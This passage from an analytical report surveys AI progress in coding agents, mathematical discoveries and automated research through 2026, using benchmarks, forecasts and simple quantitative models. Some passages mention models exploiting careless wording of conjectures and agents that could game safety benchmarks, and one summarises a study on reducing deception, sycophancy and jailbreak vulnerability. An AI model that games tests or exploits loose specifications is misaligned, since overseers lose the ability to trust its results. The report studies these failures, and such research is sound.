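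A single figure also cannot show when use increased, because the same share could result from steady growth throughout 2025 or from a surge over Christmas. Kwa (2026) reports that contributors within Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but that comparison spans too long a period to identify a change in any particular month.

Weekly counts would be much more informative, especially if they separated new users from existing ones and recorded which model each was using. A sudden increase in work per existing user just after a release would point to a better product. If work per existing user stayed flat while the number of users rose, the change would mainly be in adoption. Data on how much of the code survived review would also help, because agents can produce code faster than people can check it.

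### Four explanations

Better models could explain the reports, but so could better agent software, free time at Christmas, or programmers persuading each other to try the tools. These causes probably worked together, and each would produce different evidence.

| Explanation | Data that would tell it apart |
|---|---|
| Better models | Success and repair time on the same everyday tasks with old and new models, in identical software, with users who do not know which model they have |
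| Better agent software | The same comparison with one model in the software versions of September and December |
| The holiday | Weekly numbers of new users, compared with earlier Christmases and with countries that had no break |
| Word of mouth | Records of when each programmer first tried an agent and which colleagues or friends already used one |

**Better models** contributed. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, horizons grew by half on version 1.1 of the test suite and more than doubled on the original. Simon Willison told LeadDev that the new models could call tools for hours without getting worse, and he credited reinforcement learning on code. Improvement at the usual rate is enough to carry some tasks past their thresholds. But the tests do not show a model so far ahead of its predecessors that it could explain the reports by itself. Willison kept up his pace when he went back to an older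 model after his preview of Opus 4.5, which also suggests that the new model was not the only cause.

**Better agent software** is a plausible cause because many people used the new models through Claude Code or Codex. METR (2026) compared these products with the simpler software it normally uses for its tests. One of METR's programs, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, has copies of the model suggest several possible actions and rate them before carrying one out.

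The products, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as much text to work with in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

This is good evidence that the products did not greatly improve what a model could do alone. They were designed for working with a person, and the test did not measure whether they made that easier. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, which a real user might find helpful, but the test had no user. Software that makes changes easier to review, or lets someone correct an agent halfway through, reduces the effort of instructing and checking without raising the success rate of a model working alone. METR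 also compared the products with its own programs, not with their earlier versions, so the test does not show how much Claude Code or Codex improved that autumn.

Users also improved. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models more effectively and had better tooling and guardrails around them. These changes could look just like an improvement in the software. A test could separate the effects of experience and software by giving experienced and new users the same model and tools. If the experienced users gain much more, then some of the progress they attribute to AI comes from their own technique.

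Many people tried the tools at once because of the Christmas holiday. Willison told LeadDev that part of the excitement came from people playing with the new models over the break, though he also thought the models themselves had changed. Free time alone cannot explain why this break had such an effect, since there is one every year, or account for the improvement that the post on Cook's blog dates to the summer. The holiday could still have caused a sudden rise in use even if the tools had become useful gradually.

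**Word of mouth** can produce a surge without any change in the tools. In a simple model, the share s of programmers who use agents grows at a rate proportional to meetings between users and non-users:

ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s).

Use follows an S-curve, growing roughly exponentially while few people use the agents. Going from 10% to 90% of the community takes ln(81)/k, where k is the initial growth rate. If the number of users at first doubles every two weeks, k is about 0.35 per week and the rise takes about 13 weeks. Most of a community could therefore switch within three months even if the agents didn't change.

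Such a surge needs a tool good enough for users to recommend, so better models may have started it. The holiday may have sped it up by giving people time to act on recommendations. Word of mouth can also change how people judge a tool. Someone who has heard that agents now work may try harder to make them work, or forgive more mistakes. Having users rate models without seeing their names would help to measure this effect.

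The existing evidence best supports a combination of on-trend model improvement and unusually synchronised adoption. The models had probably become useful to many programmers over several months, and the holiday and word of mouth then led those programmers to start using the tools at about the same time. The time horizons are evidence against a sharp jump in general coding ability in November. The evidence for the role of the holiday and word of mouth is less direct, because it consists of personal reports that fit the timing rather than counts of users.

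### What forecasters expected

Forecasts written before the reports became common are useful because the forecasters could not adjust them to fit those reports. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt expected progress to "feel relatively steady" over the following year or two, with METR's time horizon doubling about every 170 days. It had been doubling about every 135 days in early 2025, but ryan_greenblatt suggested that this faster pace might have come from a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3 in April.

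Applying that rate to GPT-5's result on version 1.1 predicts 5.6 hours for a model released when Opus 4.5 was, and METR's first result was 5.3 hours. On the original suite, the forecast was 3.6 hours, well below the 4.8 that METR measured. Measured capability therefore fit the prediction of steady progress well up to November, although many programmers would soon describe their experience as far from steady.

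The same rate was less accurate in February. It gives about 7.5 hours for the release date of Opus 4.6, but the first result was 14.5 hours, later corrected to 12. The best estimate for a public model passed eight hours about six months later than ryan_greenblatt had once thought possible.

*METR Time Horizons*, written after the release of version 1.1, reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning as fast once it used a large share of their computing. METR's later estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months as of November 2026, shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

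Ajeya Cotra's forecast changed the most. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By 5 March, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could still measure it.

Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally and gave other reasons for the change. METR estimated that 19 of the software engineering tasks in its data would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

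Cotra also argued that very long projects may not be much harder than moderately long ones. A project of several months can usually be split among different people, whereas debugging a single failing test is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan and assign the pieces of a larger project while others carried them out, and together they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably would not fully work, because people on a team benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing it up well can take months.

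The January forecast has been more accurate than the March one so far, since METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median. That figure comes from harder tasks, so the March guess could still be right for the tasks it was about. But METR's check on private tasks, published two weeks after Cotra's revision, had already lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about seven hours. A forecaster who had seen that lower estimate first would have had much less reason to abandon the January forecast.

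## Mathematics: from contest problems to famous conjectures

Mathematicians describe a change like the one in coding, but it took longer and produced results that outsiders could see. In July 2025, the best AI models matched gold medallists in a contest for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. People guided the models closely in some of the successes between these two results and hardly at all in others.

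### From a contest to research questions

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems, which Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* calls the tipping point. According to the technology site The Sociable, OpenAI's model scored 35 out of 42 points, working from the official problem statements without human help. Four companies claimed gold-medal scores. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) recounts that two of their systems wrote ordinary mathematical prose and two wrote formal proofs that a computer could check. The scores showed that models could sustain careful reasoning through a hard puzzle, but not that they could do research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

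Research that autumn still needed a person at every step. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old question about whether a popular method for minimising functions always settles on the best value. Quanta Magazine reports that the model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct parts and put them into the next prompt. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full version a few days later.

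Other people were trying AI on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions that vary widely in difficulty. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, keeps a public database of more than a thousand of them. The first reported successes were mistakes. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found published solutions. On Christmas morning, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto announced an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours, someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977.

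On 4 January 2026, Barreto and his friend Liam Price got a result that held up, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. GPT-5.2 Pro worked out the solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and a second AI tool certified the proof. Barreto and Price had chosen the problem, learned to word their prompts so that it sounded easier than it was, kept trying, and checked the work.

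The First Proof challenge was designed to rule out answers copied from the literature. In *First Proof*, posted on 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set ten questions from their own research. They had proved each one in about five pages but had not published the proofs. Two commercial systems, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, did poorly. Developers then had until 13 February to try their own systems. Avigad reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten, and that experts called an OpenAI model's solution to one problem "completely correct and also quite beautiful".

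*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the human contribution is unclear because the organisers did not enforce any rules on how people worked on the problems. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences adds that it was sometimes hard to tell the AI's work from that of the mathematicians coaxing it. The organisers ran all later tests themselves.

### Famous conjectures

In April 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of Erdős Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Specialists had worked on the problem for 60 years, usually by first rewriting it in terms of probability. The model left it in its original form and found a proof of less than a page, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi,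 2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, a critic of AI hype, who found this result "reasonably interesting", unlike earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

The first historically significant result came on 20 May. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the limit is about

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant, so that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs. It used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) counts the result as autonomous, although mathematicians checked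 and streamlined the proof and improved on the result within weeks.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5. According to the conjecture, any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. The determinant measures how the map stretches volume near each point. Anyone can easily check the counterexample by putting its formulas into a computer algebra program. It is harder to tell how much Alpöge contributed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom complain that the people behind such results have not published their prompts, so human insight may have steered the search. That month, AI also settled the cycle double cover conjecture, an old question about covering a network with loops that use each link exactly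 twice.

OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August. The company said that finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, and that people then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Credit for that result is disputed. Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that OpenAI may have scooped a rival team, and that much of the news coverage left out people who had contributed key ideas, especially Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

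TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, after giving a model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The results covered most broad areas of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

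A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified the proof the next day. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him towards the end. The most famous result of the year therefore had more human direction than most of the October results.

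### Was this a jump?

dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, recorded how AI had felt to someone doing mathematics, because later accounts might make the course of events look obvious. The table sets those impressions beside test results. Several come from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult unpublished problems, whose hardest set is called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the starting point and the state of the models at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the autumn score.

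| Period | dynomight's feeling | Performance at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | toys | High-school mathematics still a challenge in the middle of the year |
| Summer 2025 | interesting toys | Gold-medal scores at the Olympiad |
| Early autumn 2025 | sometimes useful | GPT-5 Pro solves 13% of Tier 4 |
| Mid-autumn 2025 | useful for a lot | – |
| Late autumn 2025 | useful for even more | Models solve problems meant for top experts |
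| Early 2026 | "holy god" | Aletheia solves six of ten First Proof questions |

Feelings about AI also changed in steps, from seeing it as an interesting toy to being astonished by it in about half a year. That is fast, but long enough for several model releases. Other observers dated the turning point differently. Quanta Magazine chose the summer of 2025, while many mathematicians spoke of a "phase transition" only after the results of May and August 2026. We would expect these differences if each person notices the change when AI first handles the kind of mathematics they care about.

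The later scores are impressive but do not show exactly when ability rose. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once by 12 September 2026. This result is not directly comparable with GPT-5 Pro's 13%, because it counts any success by any model, whereas the 13% came from a single run. A second run had already raised GPT-5 Pro's total from six problems to eight, or 17%. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's combined mathematics index.

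First Proof offers a fairer comparison, since the later rounds used similar conditions and expert graders. In the second batch, in June 2026, seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, according to Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* called the models useful but deeply flawed assistants. First Proof (2026) reports the results of the third batch, in October.

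| System | Correct, June | Correct, October | Cost per correct answer, June | Cost per correct answer, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, a program that coordinates many model calls | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | $457 | $210 |
| OpenAI's model, asked directly | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | $23 | $5 |

Two more correct answers out of ten could be partly luck, or the October questions could have been easier. The fall in cost is clearer. When asked directly, the newer OpenAI model produced correct answers for less than a quarter of the price only four months earlier.

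The October test also included a system built on Kimi K3, a model with publicly available weights. Every answer from this system contained major errors, although open models were only about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks in May. An all-or-nothing test can turn a modest lag into a score of nine to zero. But the lag also seems to be larger in mathematics than on general benchmarks, because reviewers judged the system generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025.

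These measurements fit fast, continuous improvement, but they are too sparse to rule out a jump between two releases. They also don't explain why research results went from a few minor Erdős problems in January to hundreds of manuscripts in October. Steady gains can produce such a burst in two ways.

### A checker makes rare successes useful

Suppose an AI solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

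1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 0.1% to 2% per attempt, a mathematician who tries each new model once would hardly notice. With 100 attempts, the problem would go from probably unsolved to probably solved.

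This works only if someone can find the successful attempt among the failures. At a 2% success rate, the first success takes 50 attempts on average. Suppose a mathematician needs two hours to check each attempt and would need 40 hours to solve the problem alone. By the earlier formula, p = c/T, the usefulness threshold is 5%, so the AI is not worth using. If a proof checker reduces the human effort to a minute per attempt, the threshold drops to about 0.04%, and the same AI's success rate is far above it. Computing costs set a separate limit, which is why the falling price per answer matters.

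Google DeepMind tested this approach on a large scale in May 2026. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent checking its work in Lean solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more to run on the hardest ones.

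Repeated attempts help less when they are not independent. If half of all problems have a 4% success rate per attempt and the other half are out of reach, the average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only 49% of the total. Real problems seem to vary like this. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times, and its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* ruled out the possibility that another 100 runs would solve many more problems.

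Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, found something similar with 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol and passed whatever it left unresolved to two stronger systems in turn. GPT-5.6 Sol offered a proof or counterexample for 82 of the 200 (41%), the second system for 26 of the remaining 118 (22%) and the third for 17 of the remaining 92 (18%). The rate fell even though the later systems were stronger and could read the earlier attempts, presumably because the remaining conjectures were harder.

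Lean also could not check everything in early 2026, because much of mathematics was still hard to express in it. Only one submission to the first First Proof round came with a Lean proof. When Lean isn't used, people often ask one model to check another's work. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes giving promising arguments to two or three other models before reading them critically, but warns that models' errors are not independent, so several models may miss the same mistake.

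Even a correct formal proof may prove the wrong statement, because Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Jenne and colleagues similarly saw models exploit careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture with a network consisting of a single point, a case that whoever posed the conjecture probably meant to exclude. In the first two rounds, about 60% of the counterexamples that passed an AI review were standard examples that a specialist would know to try.

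### A stock of unsolved problems

The second mechanism is a selection effect. The problems that remain open are those that people have failed to solve or have not seriously tried. AI can therefore improve for years without solving any that people have worked on hard. Once it passes the limit of human ability, problems that have accumulated for decades come within its reach.

Suppose each problem has a difficulty x, people have solved everything up to difficulty H, and D(x) is the number of open problems per unit of difficulty above that. If AI can solve everything up to a level a, which rises over time, then the rate at which it solves open problems is

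zero while a is below H, and D(a) × da/dt once a is above H.

If there are 500 open problems per unit of difficulty and AI ability rises by a tenth of a unit per month, the rate of solutions jumps from zero to 50 a month when AI passes H, even though ability has risen at a constant speed. Before that point, an observer who counted only solved conjectures would have seen no progress.

In May 2026, Litt wondered why models, which knew far more mathematics than any person and could reason well, were not already making big discoveries. The stock model would help explain this. Under that model, a system just short of the human limit makes no big discoveries, however much it knows. Castelvecchi's article containing Litt's remark appeared in *Nature* the day after OpenAI announced its unit distance result.

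The real boundary is less sharp, which spreads the burst over more time. Many Erdős problems were open mainly because few people had looked at them, so AI could solve some before it matched leading mathematicians. AI also did much better in some fields than in others. Bloom said in May that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics.

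The model also predicts that the remaining problems will be harder. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom's database listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in 2026. Bloom chose 68 of the open ones for their interest and difficulty, and Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on them. Each system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and, according to Epoch AI (2026), 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. So if few open problems are just beyond AI's current level, a burst of solutions can end while AI is still improving at the same speed.

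### Counting the failures

Announcements are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. Tao told Quanta Magazine that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". For instance, Price and Barreto tried batches of problems, but the reports of their successes omit the number of failures.

Some groups have published both numbers. The table includes an early trial of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs to search for mathematical objects.

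| Trial | Problems tried | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first half of 2025 | 67 | 23 small improvements on the best known result | 34% |
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions, plus 9 old ones rediscovered | 0.6% new |
| Google DeepMind with Lean, Erdős problems, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solved | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 with solutions or progress | 9% |
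| GPT-6 Astra on Bloom's selection | 68 | 2 solved | 3% |

The shares do not form a trend, because the problems differed greatly in difficulty and the trials defined success differently. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down OpenAI's 372 results. By the company's account, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Full solutions therefore came to about 6% of the problems tried. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results, and OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 within days. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on which problems the company tries.

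Nine per cent is still a remarkable success rate for problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, excluding failed attempts. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the full cost per result was about $1,000 to $11,000.

Progress also looks more sudden when measured by the number of solutions than by the success rate, because the number of solutions depends on how many problems were tried. OpenAI's roughly 234 full solutions in October were 26 times as many as Google DeepMind's nine in May, but OpenAI had tried about 11 times as many problems, and its success rate was about 2.3 times as high. Most of the increase therefore came from trying more problems. This comparison may understate the gain in ability, because OpenAI's list included many major problems and did not require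 a formal proof.

### What mathematicians gain

Solving an open problem is different from helping a mathematician work. dynomight says current AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, but estimates that it raises productivity by only about 50%, because proving is just one part of the work and AI is still bad at other parts. This is one person's impression, and the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

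Models became useful to some mathematicians well before they solved open problems. Ryu used them in the summer of 2025 to fill gaps in his lecture notes, and they sometimes found errors in his reasoning. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich said they became good conversation partners during 2025. Many colleagues gave up on the models because so much of their output was wrong, but he was willing to ignore the bad ideas and keep the good ones. In terms of the delegation model, checking took Schmitt less effort, so he reached his threshold sooner.

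Using AI for mathematics still takes substantial human work. Idrissi uses models to find references, write code and look for counterexamples, but says they need considerable supervision. In First Proof's October round, reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. A third of the answers from ProofCouncil, the best system, received negative average scores for writing quality. A mathematician who wants to build on such a proof may have to redo much of the explanation and attribution.

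For some people, the solutions reduced the value of their own work. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying to solve more because he saw "no point anymore". But Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and does mathematics in his spare time, takes ideas from models and turns them into simpler and more general proofs. He says AI has made him more productive, and he still enjoys the work.

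### What remains to be done

In his essay, Tao asks what mathematicians want from a solved problem, rather than what AI can do. He answers with five successive stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and making the result part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has sped up the first two stages most. If the others do not keep pace, mathematics moves from a scarcity of proofs to what he calls "proof indigestion".

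Tao thinks better AI writing would only partly ease this. Readers learn which steps are hard from the places where an author visibly struggled. A model can smooth over those places and leave a proof that is easy to read but hard to learn from. He expects the last stage to be the hardest to automate because it depends on many people slowly coming to agree.

The mathematician Matt Baker expects AI soon to be at least as creative as the best mathematicians. But he argues that solving hard problems is only a small part of the job, since mathematicians also find good definitions, create theories, connect distant subjects and teach. He expects some of them to manage AI systems, which would make mathematics more like a laboratory science, and others to digest and explain what AI discovers. He also has dozens of problems in his notebooks that public models cannot solve, and says he could easily think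 of harder ones. Mathematicians can therefore replace the open problems that AI solves, although people may care less about the new ones.

Their disagreement matters for how long human work will last. Some of the tasks on Baker's list are safe only while AI is worse at them than people are. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics at the company Axiom, said in May 2026 that building theories was "completely out of reach" for machines, but better models could change that. Tao's last stages would still need people however much AI improves, because a human community can't understand something unless its members do some of the work. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, makes a similar argument about deciding which mathematics matters. After the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, he urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to their subject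 instead of trying to predict it.

Tao would make human understanding a condition of publication. He would not publish a result, even with a formally verified proof, if its authors could not give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Under that rule, published mathematics could grow only as fast as people learned to explain new results, no matter how many AI could prove.

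## Research tasks: what has been measured

AI research combines programming, where a test can show within minutes whether something works, with choices that nobody can judge for months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. In January 2026, code was the largest category of the agents' output. By August they were producing more in every category, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the output. Output is a poor measure of planning, because a decision can take far less text than a program. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which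 ideas and results to pursue.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. Running time doesn't measure results, so OpenAI also estimated how often the agents succeeded. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person.

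A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave new figures from a revised method. The table shows the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
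| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gain in usefulness could be larger than it appears from these numbers. Suppose instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes on a three-hour task and an hour on a six-hour task, and the researcher redoes every failure by hand. By the formula pT − c, the average saving on the three-hour task rises from 11 minutes in March to 53 in October. On the six-hour task, an average loss of 13 minutes becomes a saving of 66. Under these assumptions, agents became useful for six-hour tasks between March and October, but two measurements cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

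Researchers can also correct the agent along the way, which takes less effort than redoing the work. In the September analysis, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce that month that it had built an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows human direction, whereas the table counts only work that needed none.

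The choice of tasks can distort the trend in success rates. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models for users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents did not improve.

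The overall success rate can also fall while agents improve. Suppose agents improve from 79% to 90% at monitoring and from 25% to 40% at inference code, and researchers respond by giving them more of the hard work. If monitoring falls from 40% to 10% of the tasks and inference code makes up the rest, the overall rate drops from 47% to 45%. Grouping tasks by length does not solve this, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

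OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the figures do not isolate changes in capability. Its two reports contain signs of changes that could have pushed the success rate either way. Monitoring, which has a high success rate, was one of the categories that grew most between January and August, but researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks. OpenAI could separate changes in capability from changes in the tasks by giving new models a fixed sample of old tasks, or by calculating what the October success rate would have been with March's mix of work.

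The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If these were 30% of all tasks and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the success rate across all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Many of the missing tasks probably had no clear right answer, so the remaining ones are likely to resemble the checkable work that agents do best.

The median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, also rose, from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. If some of the added spending paid for longer or repeated attempts, success rates reflect bigger budgets as well as better models.

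Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. Such answers are weak evidence of actual speed. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and people's poor calibration on similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

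### Research that a program can score

Controlled tests avoid the problem of changing tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment on what AI models add to a person's work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

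This design fixes two problems with METR's trials with software developers. Participants cannot hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and nobody has to work without AI. But it measures the difference between two models, so it does not estimate how much either one helps compared with working alone. It also covers only one task, which has an exact score, and it counts only active human time, not time spent waiting.

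The size of the effect also depends on whether it is measured as speed or as improvement, because optimisation usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. If improvement grew with the logarithm of one plus the hours worked, a 1.8-fold speed-up at this point would mean that people with Fable 5 had achieved only about 30% more improvement in the same time.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten known failures in small open models. These failures included deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents had to improve the models' scores on several safety benchmarks at once without greatly reducing their general ability.

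The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because an agent that optimises a score can learn to exploit the test. The best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start with did not improve their results.

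The result is impressive, but the people who framed the problem had already done much of the hardest part by choosing failures that existing benchmarks could measure. This let the agents test whether a method worked. The study also compared the agents with the ideas of experienced researchers, who did not have the same opportunity to experiment. Chen and colleagues conclude only that automating research on well-characterised failures may be practical in the near term.

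### Research that only people can judge

METR now also tests work that has no simple score. In September, METR (2026) published an assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 that included a test of conceptual argument and an open-ended research task that concluded with a written report. The assessment also included a competition to train a small language model quickly.

In the November test, which asked models to design evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, also reports that METR described newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

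Both can be true if a design can reach the bar without being good enough for METR to use. The ratings therefore support calling the best models' work borderline, but not calling any of the designs useful. They also partly answer the question about a score of zero that follows from the yardstick view, because the quality of the designs rose while the number of useful ones stayed at zero. METR's Matt Putz nevertheless expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

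In another of METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The difficult part of this task is recognising good work rather than producing it, and other studies find the same weakness when models choose research.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

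The scores are imprecise because there are so few pairs. A model that guessed would score at least 60%, or about 55 correct answers, about 4% of the time. If ten models guessed independently, at least one would score that high about a third of the time. The later scores therefore do not show that newer models have become worse at choosing proposals, but they show no sign of improvement either, even though general capability rose quickly over the same months. The test is also limited because experts disagree on about a quarter of the pairs.

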